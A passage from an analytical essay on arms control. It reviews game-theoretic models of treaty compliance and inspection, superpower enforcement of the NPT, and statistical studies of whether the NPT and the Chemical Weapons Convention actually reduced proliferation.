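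| Years until detection | Lowest d if cheating pays 5 | Lowest d if cheating pays 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

A leader who cares only about results while in office, and has a 15 per cent chance of losing office each year, has a d of 0.85. That leader would just about keep an ordinary deal even if cheating took four years to detect, but would break a deal over a decisive weapon even if the other side detected the cheating within a year.

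Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to race every year, its best reply is to race too, and both can keep racing indefinitely. The threat to punish a cheater by racing for ever is also less credible than the algebra suggests, because a government that carries it out gets 1 point a year when it could forgive the cheater and go back to getting 3. And if both governments knew in which year the contest would end, the deal would fail from the start. Neither could punish cheating in the last year, so both would cheat then. Cheating the year before would therefore put no future cooperation at risk, so both would cheat that year too, and so on back to the first year.

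### Treaties that ask for little

In a 1996 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used similar reasoning against a hopeful school of international lawyers. The lawyers had noticed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little change from them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what governments would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives governments more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

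In a shallower version of the game, mutual restraint yields 2 and cheating yields 2.5. A government that expects detection within a year will then comply at any d above 0.33, compared with 0.50 in the original game. This result depends on the temptation to cheat growing faster than the benefit of restraint as the deal deepens. Here, moving from the shallower deal to the original one doubles the benefit of restraint over racing, from 1 to 2, but quadruples the extra reward for cheating, from 0.5 to 2.

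By this measure the 1963 test ban was shallow on weapons development, so the superpowers' good record of compliance is little evidence that it restrained them. It was deeper on fallout if they would otherwise have kept testing in the atmosphere. Measuring depth always requires guessing what governments would have done without a treaty, and the selection effect makes this hard.

### Two superpowers as joint enforcers

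Nonproliferation involves well over a hundred governments rather than two. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) presents a model in which the cartel and bargain accounts of the NPT are both true, but neither is sufficient alone.

In their account, most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than build a bomb themselves, and they comply willingly with this grand bargain as long as others do. A few states want the bomb anyway. If nobody stops them, their neighbours lose their reason to abstain and the bargain starts to break down, so the superpowers act as a cartel to coerce the few. Coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only because so few states need it. Hal Brands, in the reviews that Maddux introduced, stresses how the bargain and the cartel support each other. A government gives up the bomb more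 readily when it expects the great powers to keep its neighbours from getting one.

The superpowers also had to trust each other to some extent. A superpower that coerced a state alone would bear the whole burden, and its rival could gain a client by protecting or supplying the target. Either could also have let its own allies arm while the other restrained its allies. Coe and Vaynman think this temptation is why the NPT did not come sooner. Until well into the 1960s, they write, each superpower saw "substantial advantages to be gained from selective proliferation" to its clients. After France obstructed NATO and China broke with Moscow, both superpowers concluded that allies with nuclear weapons were harder to manage.

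To test the model, Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or failed to comply with it, and the data supported the model's predictions. They also found in the negotiating record that the two governments pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty and declined to help states the other was pressuring. They concluded that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier statistical studies had not found. The disagreement may arise partly because those studies compared members with non-members. If the superpowers also coerced states outside the treaty, the two groups would look alike even though the regime had restrained both.

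The historical part of the argument is easier to attack. Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, doubts that trouble with France and China changed the superpowers' minds. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States mattered more, because it made preventing a war more urgent than strengthening alliances. In his view, Moscow's main worry was always West Germany. He cites the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat had said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one could bring a third world war. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

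That is an exception to joint enforcement, but one exception does not refute a claim about the general pattern. The two explanations for why the superpowers changed their minds are also hard to separate, because the quarrels with China and France and the Soviet missiles that could reach American cities all came within a few years. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, is closer to Coe and Vaynman. He argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared such challenges could lead to war between them.

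The model assumes two dominant powers. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asked what would happen if the United States had to enforce the rules alone or if China did not want to share the work. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition between the great powers is now eroding the cooperation the system relied on.

### Inspection that helps an attacker

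In the repeated game, the detection time is given. Real governments can shorten it by letting inspectors in, and they should if a deal would leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do this because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal how to attack the state that complies.

The model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. The two are bargaining over something they both want, such as territory or influence, and the watching state can offer a better settlement in return for restraint. If it catches the other arming, it withdraws the offer and responds with war, sanctions or an arms race. With some letters changed, a deal without inspectors is possible when

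d × [p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − c.

In this condition, p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given round, and q is the chance that spies or satellites notice it if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides by avoiding a conflict, G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and c is the cost of one round of work. The left side is the largest reward the watching state can offer, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. The right side is the cheater's expected profit.

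Suppose the stakes are worth 1 point a round, d is 0.95 and c is 0.1. The stakes are then worth 20 points over time. A conflict now would leave the watching state with 10 points and the other with 6, wasting 4. With the new weapon, the other state could secure 16. So S is 4 and G is 10. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success each round, the deal holds as long as the watching state has at least a 14 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 34 per cent. A technically advanced state therefore needs closer watching than a less advanced one. If the weapon were less decisive and secured only 14 points, the required chance of detection would fall from 34 to 22 per cent.

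The last change bears on the choice between capping a weapon and abolishing it. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret bombs matter much less to a rival that has a hundred of its own. Under a complete ban, however, a single sighting proves a violation, an advantage they do not discuss at that point. Abolition may therefore raise both q and G, and which effect is larger depends on the weapon. G is small for a hidden nerve-gas shell, which may be why governments could abolish gas.

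When spies and satellites are not good enough, the arming state can raise q by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also see air defences, stockpiles and guard routines. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of success, the watching state could get 10 from a conflict without inspection, and the deal survives only if inspection raises that to no more than about 12. Above that, the watching state does better by attacking with what it has learned, or the host does better by expelling the inspectors and arming. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

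Large objects that take years to build, such as battleships, are easy to monitor from outside. Monitoring activities that are small, quick or similar to civilian work requires intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, which would take inspectors to a few big plants, with a ban on turning the material into bombs, which would take them to any military base that tests explosives. They also expect the trade-off between verification and secrecy to be worse for secretive states, because inspectors there learn more of what the government wanted to hide.

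The historical cases follow this pattern fairly closely. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships without inspectors. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new battleship "from one source or another". The powers could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and conscription could quickly fill the ranks. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because its own stocks were so low that a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and revealing this to France would have destroyed the value of Britain's promise to defend it.

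In the 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles first stalled over an American demand to inspect any missile site at any time. Soviet officials refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. The final treaty gave inspectors continuous access to only one production plant on each side. American engineers also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

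Iraq is their example of a deal that failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that the next request might endanger the regime. Iraq had ended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as proof that it was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

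Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off explains. The direction of causation is also unclear in the missile case. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were using secrecy to conceal waste and incompetence, and so judged inspection to be safe. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want a treaty by then, and wanting one may have made its inspections seem less alarming to him.

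The Biological Weapons Convention shows another limit of the model. Neither superpower could reliably monitor the other's laboratories, so the model implies that no deal was possible, yet both signed. Coe and Vaynman count something as a deal only if nobody arms, so the convention did not qualify, because the Soviet Union was arming. The model predicts the Soviet cheating better than it predicts that both countries would sign.

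### Hidden programmes and preventive war

Iraq also raises the question of what a government should do when it suspects a programme and has no deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that works towards a bomb while a rival watches with imperfect intelligence. An early attack could mean fighting a war over a programme that might have stalled, so the rival waits until a bomb seems close. Even if neither state acts foolishly, the outcome then depends a good deal on chance. The programme may succeed before the rival notices, or a false impression of progress may lead the rival into a war that better information would have prevented.

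Bas and Coe's model implies that common measures meant to reduce proliferation, such as delaying a programme or improving surveillance, may encourage it. This is probably because a rival with more time and better warning can wait longer before attacking, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state that runs it. Bas and Coe also compared the model with the historical record and found that programmes' progress and intelligence estimates of it explained most encounters between a would-be nuclear state and a potential attacker.

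In a later article, *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, Bas and Coe (2018) asked when the two sides could strike a bargain instead. They found that a deal was possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict, and that it was most likely either early, when the programme was rudimentary, or late, when success seemed near. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one depends on the threat of immediate attack and has to offer more. A government that expects the better offer later will therefore turn down the early one and keep building. A weak state can also have reason to advance its position before it accepts a limit, even if it never means to finish the weapon.

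Spaniel (2019) asks whether a stronger state can use concessions to permanently dissuade a rising state from building weapons. The rising state does not build if the threat of preventive war is credible. It also does not build if weapons cost too much, even without threats or concessions. Such a state would probably sign a treaty gladly, and the treaty would then be credited with restraint it did not cause. The stronger state needs to offer concessions only in the middle range between these cases, and they must be roughly equal in value to the weapons programme. It keeps offering them because the rising state can start building if they stop.

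### When an enforcer keeps a violation secret

In all these models, better information looks useful to the side that wants restraint, apart from its effects on security. But Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), found a reason for an enforcer to hide what it knows. Their model has three players: a possible violator, an enforcer with good intelligence, and a neighbour that would rather not arm but will if the violator has.

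Suppose the neighbour gets 6 points from staying unarmed if the other state is unarmed and 3 if the other state is armed. Arming gets it 4 points if the other state is unarmed and 5 if the other state is armed. The neighbour will stay unarmed as long as it thinks the chance that the other state has cheated is below 50 per cent. If it starts with a suspicion of 40 per cent, it will comply if the enforcer says nothing and arm if the enforcer announces the violation. The enforcer should keep quiet only if exposure would not make the violator stop and the neighbour would otherwise comply.

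The result depends on the neighbour's uncertainty about others' aims. Carnegie and Carson prove that in a version of the model where everyone knows everyone else's aims, the enforcer never hides a violation, because the neighbour can work out what happened anyway. Secrecy also becomes less effective with use, because once other governments learn that the enforcer sometimes conceals cheating, its silence no longer reassures them.

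Israel is the clearest example. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that public knowledge of the weapon would push Arab states to seek their own or Soviet nuclear protection, and would discourage countries such as West Germany from joining the NPT. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons. Carnegie and Carson find the same combination of a violator that would not back down and other states worried by its programme in India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In each case the United States tried to limit attention to the programme.

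A simpler explanation for many of the same cases is that governments often overlook what useful partners do. The United States wanted help from Israel, Pakistan and, during the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq. South Korea and Taiwan are evidence against this explanation, since both were close partners and Washington still disclosed its intelligence about them. But Carnegie and Carson count privately telling another government as publicising a programme, so a "publicised" programme could have had very little public exposure.

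Other research suggests that a regime's reputation does matter. Kaplow (2014) found in data on nonproliferation violations that a regime's past record affects later compliance. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021), which draws on American, South African and IAEA sources, argues that a government caught cheating backs down more easily if it can keep denying it.

### What the models imply about consolidation

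A secure lead can make the leading power easier to hold to a deal. In the repeated game, a leader with a large enough arsenal might raise its payoff only from 3 to 3.5 by secretly adding weapons. If cheating takes four years to detect, this leader complies at any d above 0.67, while an ordinary rival needs d above 0.84. The comparison between a hundred weapons and none shows the same effect. In 1946 the first country to cheat on a ban could have become the only one with atomic bombs, whereas by 1972 a few hidden missiles would have changed very little.

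The payoffs are different for the side that is behind. If a freeze locks in its inferiority and gives it 2 points instead of 3, it needs a d of at least 0.93 to comply, given the same delay. If it also expects to catch up, so that racing is worth 2.5 points, it should refuse the freeze however good the inspections are. France and China were in roughly this position in 1963. China's refusal to discuss limits in 2026 follows the same logic if its leaders expect to gain ground.

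Much then depends on whether the leader can compensate the follower. Coe and Vaynman assume that it can. In their model, a deal is possible whenever it saves enough to share, however the two sides divide the saving, so inferiority by itself never blocks one. The NPT came closest to this arrangement, with its promises of peaceful technology and, for some members, American protection. But the follower also has to believe that the compensation will continue. In Spaniel's model it continues because the follower could still build the weapon. If the leader were so far ahead that the follower could never catch up, it would no longer face that threat and would have no reason to keep compensating the follower.

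Governments may also want a limit because it favors them. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several at once in the 1972 ABM Treaty. A limit designed for advantage leaves the rival worse off, so the rival will agree only if it is compensated or misjudges its own prospects.

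Critics are suspicious of powers that build up first and accept limits afterwards, because they may be protecting a lead. The models supply an innocent explanation, in which only a large arsenal makes it safe to trust a rival who could cheat a little without being caught. The dates of tests and treaties look the same in both cases, but the governments' reasoning differs. The American record contains both kinds of reasoning. McNamara told senators in 1963 that the test ban would prolong American superiority, while American planners in the same decade turned down limits they could not verify and accepted similar ones once satellites could count Soviet missiles.

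## Counts and statistical studies: what slowed, and whether treaties slowed it

If the NPT restrained its members, fewer states have nuclear weapons now than would have them without it. Nobody can observe the number without the treaty, so writers often use an old forecast instead. In 1963, when four states had the bomb, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. Nine have it in 2026. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, starts from the gap between forecast and outcome and examines why so few states built the bomb.

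### Why the old forecasts are a poor baseline

Kennedy's figure was the most speculative part of the evidence he had. McNamara's secret study named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China and Israel had it by then, and India and South Africa got it later. The list was fairly accurate, although it missed Pakistan and North Korea. Kennedy's much larger figure came from a further guess that the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five, which would let many more countries afford one.

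Forecasts also changed in response to events. According to Asterisk, the CIA expected one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's 1974 test it listed ten potential ones. Israel and India both built a device between 1966 and 1976, so the NPT's first years look like a slight failure against the earlier forecast. The treaty looks like a great success against the later one, because only three more states have built a bomb since India's test.

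Most forecasters counted the states that could build a bomb and assumed they would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "so far no country has resisted the temptation". Canada had already resisted it, despite having a large reactor and scientists who had worked on the wartime bomb project.

Some forecasts were also meant to prompt action that would prevent what they predicted. Kennedy gave his warning while he was trying to win support for a test ban, and a frightening number helped his case. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) describes the old belief that civilian reactors would spread the bomb as partly a "self-defeating prophecy". Because governments feared this, they watched countries with reactors closely and threatened them with sanctions, and countries that relied on nuclear power had more to lose. On this account, the gap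 between forecast and outcome reflects a real effort to stop the spread. But that effort included alliances, threats and export controls as well as the treaty, so the gap cannot show how much the treaty contributed.

### Counting the states that tried

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) found that 31 states had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. More states therefore stopped before launching a programme (14) than after launching one (7).

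These totals depend on definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's data, counts a state as possessing nuclear weapons once it has an explosive device it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. It counts a state as pursuing them if the state has an active programme to get them, or to be able to build them at short notice. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not count as possessors because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their soil, which leaves South Africa as the only state that has given up its own nuclear weapons.

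Historians still disagree about which states had programmes. One published summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen launched programmes instead of seventeen. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow counts sixteen states with programmes since 1968, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states, for a total of at least 21. The extra cases are mostly states such as Romania and Yugoslavia, where research never got far and the leaders' intentions are hard to establish.

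The table combines the usual dates for a first weapon with Kaplow's list of new programmes, which covers 1968 to 2010. It dates India's first weapon to the late 1980s, when India could deliver a bomb. The dates for South Africa and Pakistan are approximate.

| Decade | Acquired a first weapon | Started a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union | Before the data begin |
| 1950s | Britain | Before the data begin |
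| 1960s | France, China, Israel | Mostly before the data begin |
| 1970s | South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea |
| 1980s | India, Pakistan | Iran (again), North Korea, Romania, Yugoslavia |
| 1990s | None | None |
| 2000s | North Korea | Syria |
| 2010s and 2020s | None | After the data end |

Nuclear weapons spread more slowly after the NPT opened for signature. Six of the ten states that have ever had them got them before then, and four in the 58 years since. But Kaplow's list shows the most new programmes in the 1970s, just after the treaty took effect, and four of the nine states that started one then were members for at least part of the time. If the treaty discouraged programmes, it took a while to do so. The number of new programmes fell in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments had tightened export rules and the Cold War was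 ending.

The treaty's record looks better for programmes that had already begun. Nine of Kaplow's sixteen states belonged to the NPT at some point during their programmes, and of those only North Korea built a bomb, after leaving the treaty. Of the seven that were outside it, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa succeeded, while Argentina, Brazil and Sweden stopped. The gap between one in nine and four in seven overstates the treaty's effect, because Israel had finished its bomb before there was a treaty to join, and India and Pakistan stayed out to keep the option of building one.

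### Counting the weapons

Existing arsenals kept growing for 18 years after the NPT opened for signature, from about 39,000 warheads to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, about 83 per cent below the peak. About 9,745 of those were available for use, and most of the rest were retired Russian and American warheads awaiting dismantlement. The total is still falling only because those retired warheads are being dismantled. The estimate of usable warheads was about 130 higher than a year earlier, partly because the estimators had revised their view of Russia's forces.

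Much of the decline came before any treaty required it. By official figures published later, the American stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 11,500 in 1993, a year before START I entered into force. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced, without a treaty, that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Both governments had signed START I that summer, so the prospect of a treaty may have helped. But START I limited long-range weapons, not the artillery shells and short-range missiles that made up a good part of the cuts.

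Eight governments declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent to the OPCW, and all of it has been destroyed. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States declared about 27,800 tonnes and finished in July 2023. Both missed the convention's last possible extended deadline, April 2012, by which time the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia a little over 60 per cent. Other governments paid for part of the Russian work. In the United States, people living near the depots fought plans for incinerators, and Congress made the army find another method for the last two sites.

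The delays did not leave either army with a usable chemical arsenal, so they are better evidence of the difficulty of the job than of bad faith. The tonnage destroyed is a poor measure of the convention's effect, since American law already required most of the American destruction. The convention deserves more credit for the Russian total, and for giving both countries a way to check on each other. The count also omits anything a government chose not to declare.

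### How membership can mislead

Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders is a poor way to measure its effect. Suppose 80 of 100 states join a treaty against the bomb and four of them (5 per cent) seek one anyway, while ten of the 20 that stay out (50 per cent) seek one. We can infer very little about the treaty's effect from the size of that 45-percentage-point gap, because the effect depends on how many of the 80 members would have sought the bomb without the treaty.

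| Members that would have sought the bomb without the treaty | Programmes the treaty prevented | Part of the 45-point gap due to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | None |
| 8 | 4 | 5 points |
| 40 | 36 | All 45 points |

All three rows fit the observed figures equally well. In the first row, most states that wanted the bomb did not join the treaty, and membership only reflected what countries already intended.

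CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why membership records cannot show which row is right. Some states joined gladly because they never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure, then found that inspectors made a secret programme too risky. In still others, new leaders regretted their predecessors' decision to sign but feared that leaving would reveal their intentions. All of these states appear in the data as members without weapons, and all have good reason to say they never wanted any, because admitting otherwise would invite suspicion.

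This kind of sorting does happen. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, such as Latin America's. Among the 109 states eligible to join one, those involved in military conflicts and those with nuclear resources were less likely to ratify. But states that expected a future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, perhaps because nuclear powers are asked to promise not to attack zone members with nuclear weapons. Some states with real security worries do join, so the sorting is less consistent than the first row of the table implies.

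Researchers can narrow the range by comparing members with outsiders in a similar position. Suppose that 20 of the 100 states have a dangerous rival. Eight of them joined the treaty, and three of those eight seek the bomb. The other twelve stayed out, and nine of them seek it. Of the 80 states without a rival, 72 joined and one of those seeks the bomb, while eight stayed out and one of those seeks it. If members had sought the bomb at the same rate as outsiders in the same position, six of the eight with a rival (75 per cent) and nine of the 72 without one (12.5 per cent) would have done so, or 15 in total. Only four did, so the estimated number of programmes the treaty prevented falls from 36 to 11.

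Even that figure depends heavily on a single case. If a historian decides that the one outsider without a rival was only doing civilian research, the expected number falls from 15 to 6, and the reduction credited to the treaty falls from 11 programmes to 2. Real studies use far more information, but they also have few programmes to work with, and there are real disputes over which states had one.

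### What the studies of membership found

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, published by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way in 2004, was an early large statistical study of the spread of nuclear weapons. Singh and Way followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and treated exploring, pursuing and acquiring the bomb as separate steps. Their hazard models estimated the chance that a state would take a step in a given year if it had not already done so. Economic development and military threats were associated with a higher chance, while a great-power ally and close ties to the world economy were associated with a lower one. The study was mainly about means and motives rather than the treaty, but it identified the factors that later researchers had to control for.

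In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke covered the years 1939 to 1992 and included the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They dated each programme from the year a country's top leader authorised it. After controlling for threats, alliances and technical capacity, they found that NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but they did not find that the treaty had deterred proliferation across the international system as a whole. Both results would be expected if the treaty merely attracted states that were already unlikely to seek nuclear weapons. Members would then look more restrained than outsiders, while the total number of programmes stayed the same. The system-wide result is weak evidence, though, because the data cover only about two decades of the treaty and there is only one international system to observe.

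In a later tally of thirteen statistical studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or no significant link. Many of the studies used overlapping data on the same few programmes, so the split is less informative than it looks. CSIS notes that small changes in how researchers classify an event can change the results.

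Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the most serious attempt to deal with selection. Using data on each country in each year, they first estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT, given its circumstances and signs of its preferences. They then matched years in which a country was a member with years in which a very similar country was not. In the matched data, the estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

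Those estimates depend on how well the states were matched. Two states can look alike in the data even if one of them secretly wants the bomb, because its government would hide that from the people who compile the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to overturn their result, but a secret wish for the bomb could be that large. On the other hand, Coe and Vaynman describe superpower pressure on states outside the treaty, which would make the comparison understate the treaty's effect.

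The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. An experiment would assign states to the treaty at random, or rerun history without it. CSIS warns that the treaty's effect may be, in the language of econometrics, a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that the existing data cannot answer.

### Evidence from inside the treaty

Kaplow studies only members, which avoids comparing them with outsiders. Under the theory that states cheat more when they see others cheating, a member's behaviour should change with the treaty's recent record. Kaplow measures that record by the change in the number of members with weapons programmes over the previous three years. The simplest analysis covers 5,662 country-years between 1968 and 2010.

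Each additional violator by this measure was associated with roughly double the odds that a member had a programme. The odds still nearly doubled after Kaplow controlled for wealth, foreign nuclear assistance, conflict, rivals, allies and type of government. Each additional percentage point in the share of members under full inspection was associated with odds about a third lower. When few members accepted inspections, the treaty's compliance record made no detectable difference, presumably because an absence of known violators is not reassuring if nobody is looking. The record began to matter once about a quarter of members had accepted inspections.

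If the NPT only sorted states by what they already intended to do, its record and its inspections should not affect members' behaviour, so Kaplow counts these results as support for the view that the treaty restrains them. The results avoid one selection problem, but the record and the share under inspection are the same for every country in a given year, so the 5,662 observations contain only 43 years' worth of variation in the two most important variables. Inspections spread in the 1990s, when programmes were ending, but the Soviet Union also collapsed in that decade, and several military governments had just given way to civilian ones. The count of violators also seems to include the state whose behaviour it is meant to explain, which would create part of the association automatically.

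### Allies, sanctions and failure

Alliances are the most popular rival explanation. A state that can rely on another country's nuclear weapons has less need of its own. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber tested this with a statistical analysis and a study of South Korea in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). They found that states with a nuclear protector were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb. Great powers often protect the countries in most danger, which would otherwise be among the most likely to want a bomb. This would make guarantees look less effective than they are.

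Kaplow's data show the opposite pattern. Among NPT members, a defence pact with a nuclear-weapon state was associated with more than ten times the odds of having a programme. The two findings may be compatible, because the superpowers pushed reluctant allies such as South Korea into the treaty, while ambitious states without a protector could stay outside it, and so outside Kaplow's sample. The conflict is a good reason for caution about any single coefficient in these studies, since the apparent effect of an alliance can change sign depending on which states are included.

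It is also unclear which part of an alliance restrains an ally. In the reviews that Maddux introduced, Hal Brands wondered how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from the American promise to defend them, and how much from the American troops who made that promise believable. The troops also gave the United States leverage, because it could threaten to withdraw them.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions have deterred governments from starting nuclear programmes, though they have rarely stopped one already under way. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Governments that depended on American trade or protection could see what they would lose by starting a programme, and most did not start one. The states that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose.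 This selection effect makes sanctions look useless, because the ones imposed fell on the hardest targets. Miller's evidence is a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

This explains the decline in new programmes after the 1970s better than the NPT's opening date does. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group also began work in those years, and many more states joined the treaty, so the statistics cannot fully separate the effects of these changes. Sanctions also work better when there is evidence of wrongdoing, which the treaty's inspectors sometimes provide.

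Membership may also soften the punishment for seeking nuclear weapons. Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, scored states by the nuclear treaties and inspection agreements they had joined, using a type of statistical model sometimes used to study political ideology in legislatures. States with a stronger record of support for nonproliferation were less likely to suffer sanctions or attacks on their nuclear sites if they sought weapons. Other governments may assume that such a state is easier to persuade to stop, or less dangerous if it succeeds. If so, even a treaty that only sorted states by their existing willingness to forgo weapons would matter, because it would affect how others treated them. But it would also slightly reduce the punishment that members in good standing could expect for cheating.

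Cost explains less of the slowdown than it once seemed to. Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb despite being poor, and Japan and West Germany chose not to, though they could easily have afforded it. Technical failure explains more of the slowdown. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans counted seven dedicated programmes that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. The science had not become harder, and much of it had by then been published. Hymans mainly blames rulers who bullied their scientists and appointed loyalists to run the laboratories.

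Foreign pressure probably lengthened the work too. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of nuclear weapons to a contest among suppliers, buyers and powers that try to block the sales. The paper finds that the United States and the Soviet Union closed off an important route to the bomb by blocking sales. This hurts a badly run programme more than a well-run one, so poor management and foreign pressure reinforce each other.

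Most states probably did not want nuclear weapons, so a raw count of members overstates the treaty's effect. But whether a state wants them can depend on what other states do. In 1962 the United Nations secretary-general asked governments on what terms they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Sixty-two replied, and most said they would do so only if their neighbours did. For a state like that, a treaty that binds its neighbours is part of the reason it does not want the weapons.

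Japan illustrates this. After China's 1964 test, Japanese officials secretly studied the nuclear option and warned the Americans that further tests by India or others, or a Chinese build-up, might lead Japan to seek its own weapons. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. A Japanese defence study that re-examined the question in 1994 and 1995 listed damage to the nonproliferation system among the drawbacks of a Japanese bomb. The American alliance probably mattered more to Japan throughout. Still, Japan was partly a state that did not want the bomb and partly one that the treaty restrained, and a regression would have to record it as one or the other.

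### Why nobody has run the same tests on gas

There is no comparable body of statistical work on the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Our WMD treaties are working* judges that the convention and other treaties on weapons of mass destruction have curbed the weapons' spread and use, but for chemical weapons that judgement has to rest on individual cases.

The effect of the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to measure statistically, partly because almost every state has joined. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. Four states are too few to compare with 193, especially when South Sudan did not exist until 2011 and two of the others have long been suspected of keeping chemical weapons. The NPT, by contrast, took more than twenty years to attract some important members, including France, China and South Africa, so researchers have many years of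 data on non-members.

The outcome is also harder to measure for chemical weapons. A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, and seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. A chemical programme may be a few rooms in a pesticide factory, and lists of suspected holders have relied heavily on intelligence that later proved wrong, most famously about Iraq in 2003. Researchers could count gas attacks instead, but these were rare both before and after the convention, and the war in Syria accounts for most of the recent ones.

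Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang came closest to such a study in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), which examined how the pursuits of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are related. States that sought one kind tended to seek the others too, but once they had nuclear weapons, they were less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones. This is consistent with the idea that the United States and Russia found it easier to scrap their chemical weapons because they were keeping their nuclear ones. The Soviet Union is a very large exception, since it built up huge chemical and biological programmes long after it had the bomb.

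## What inspectors found and missed

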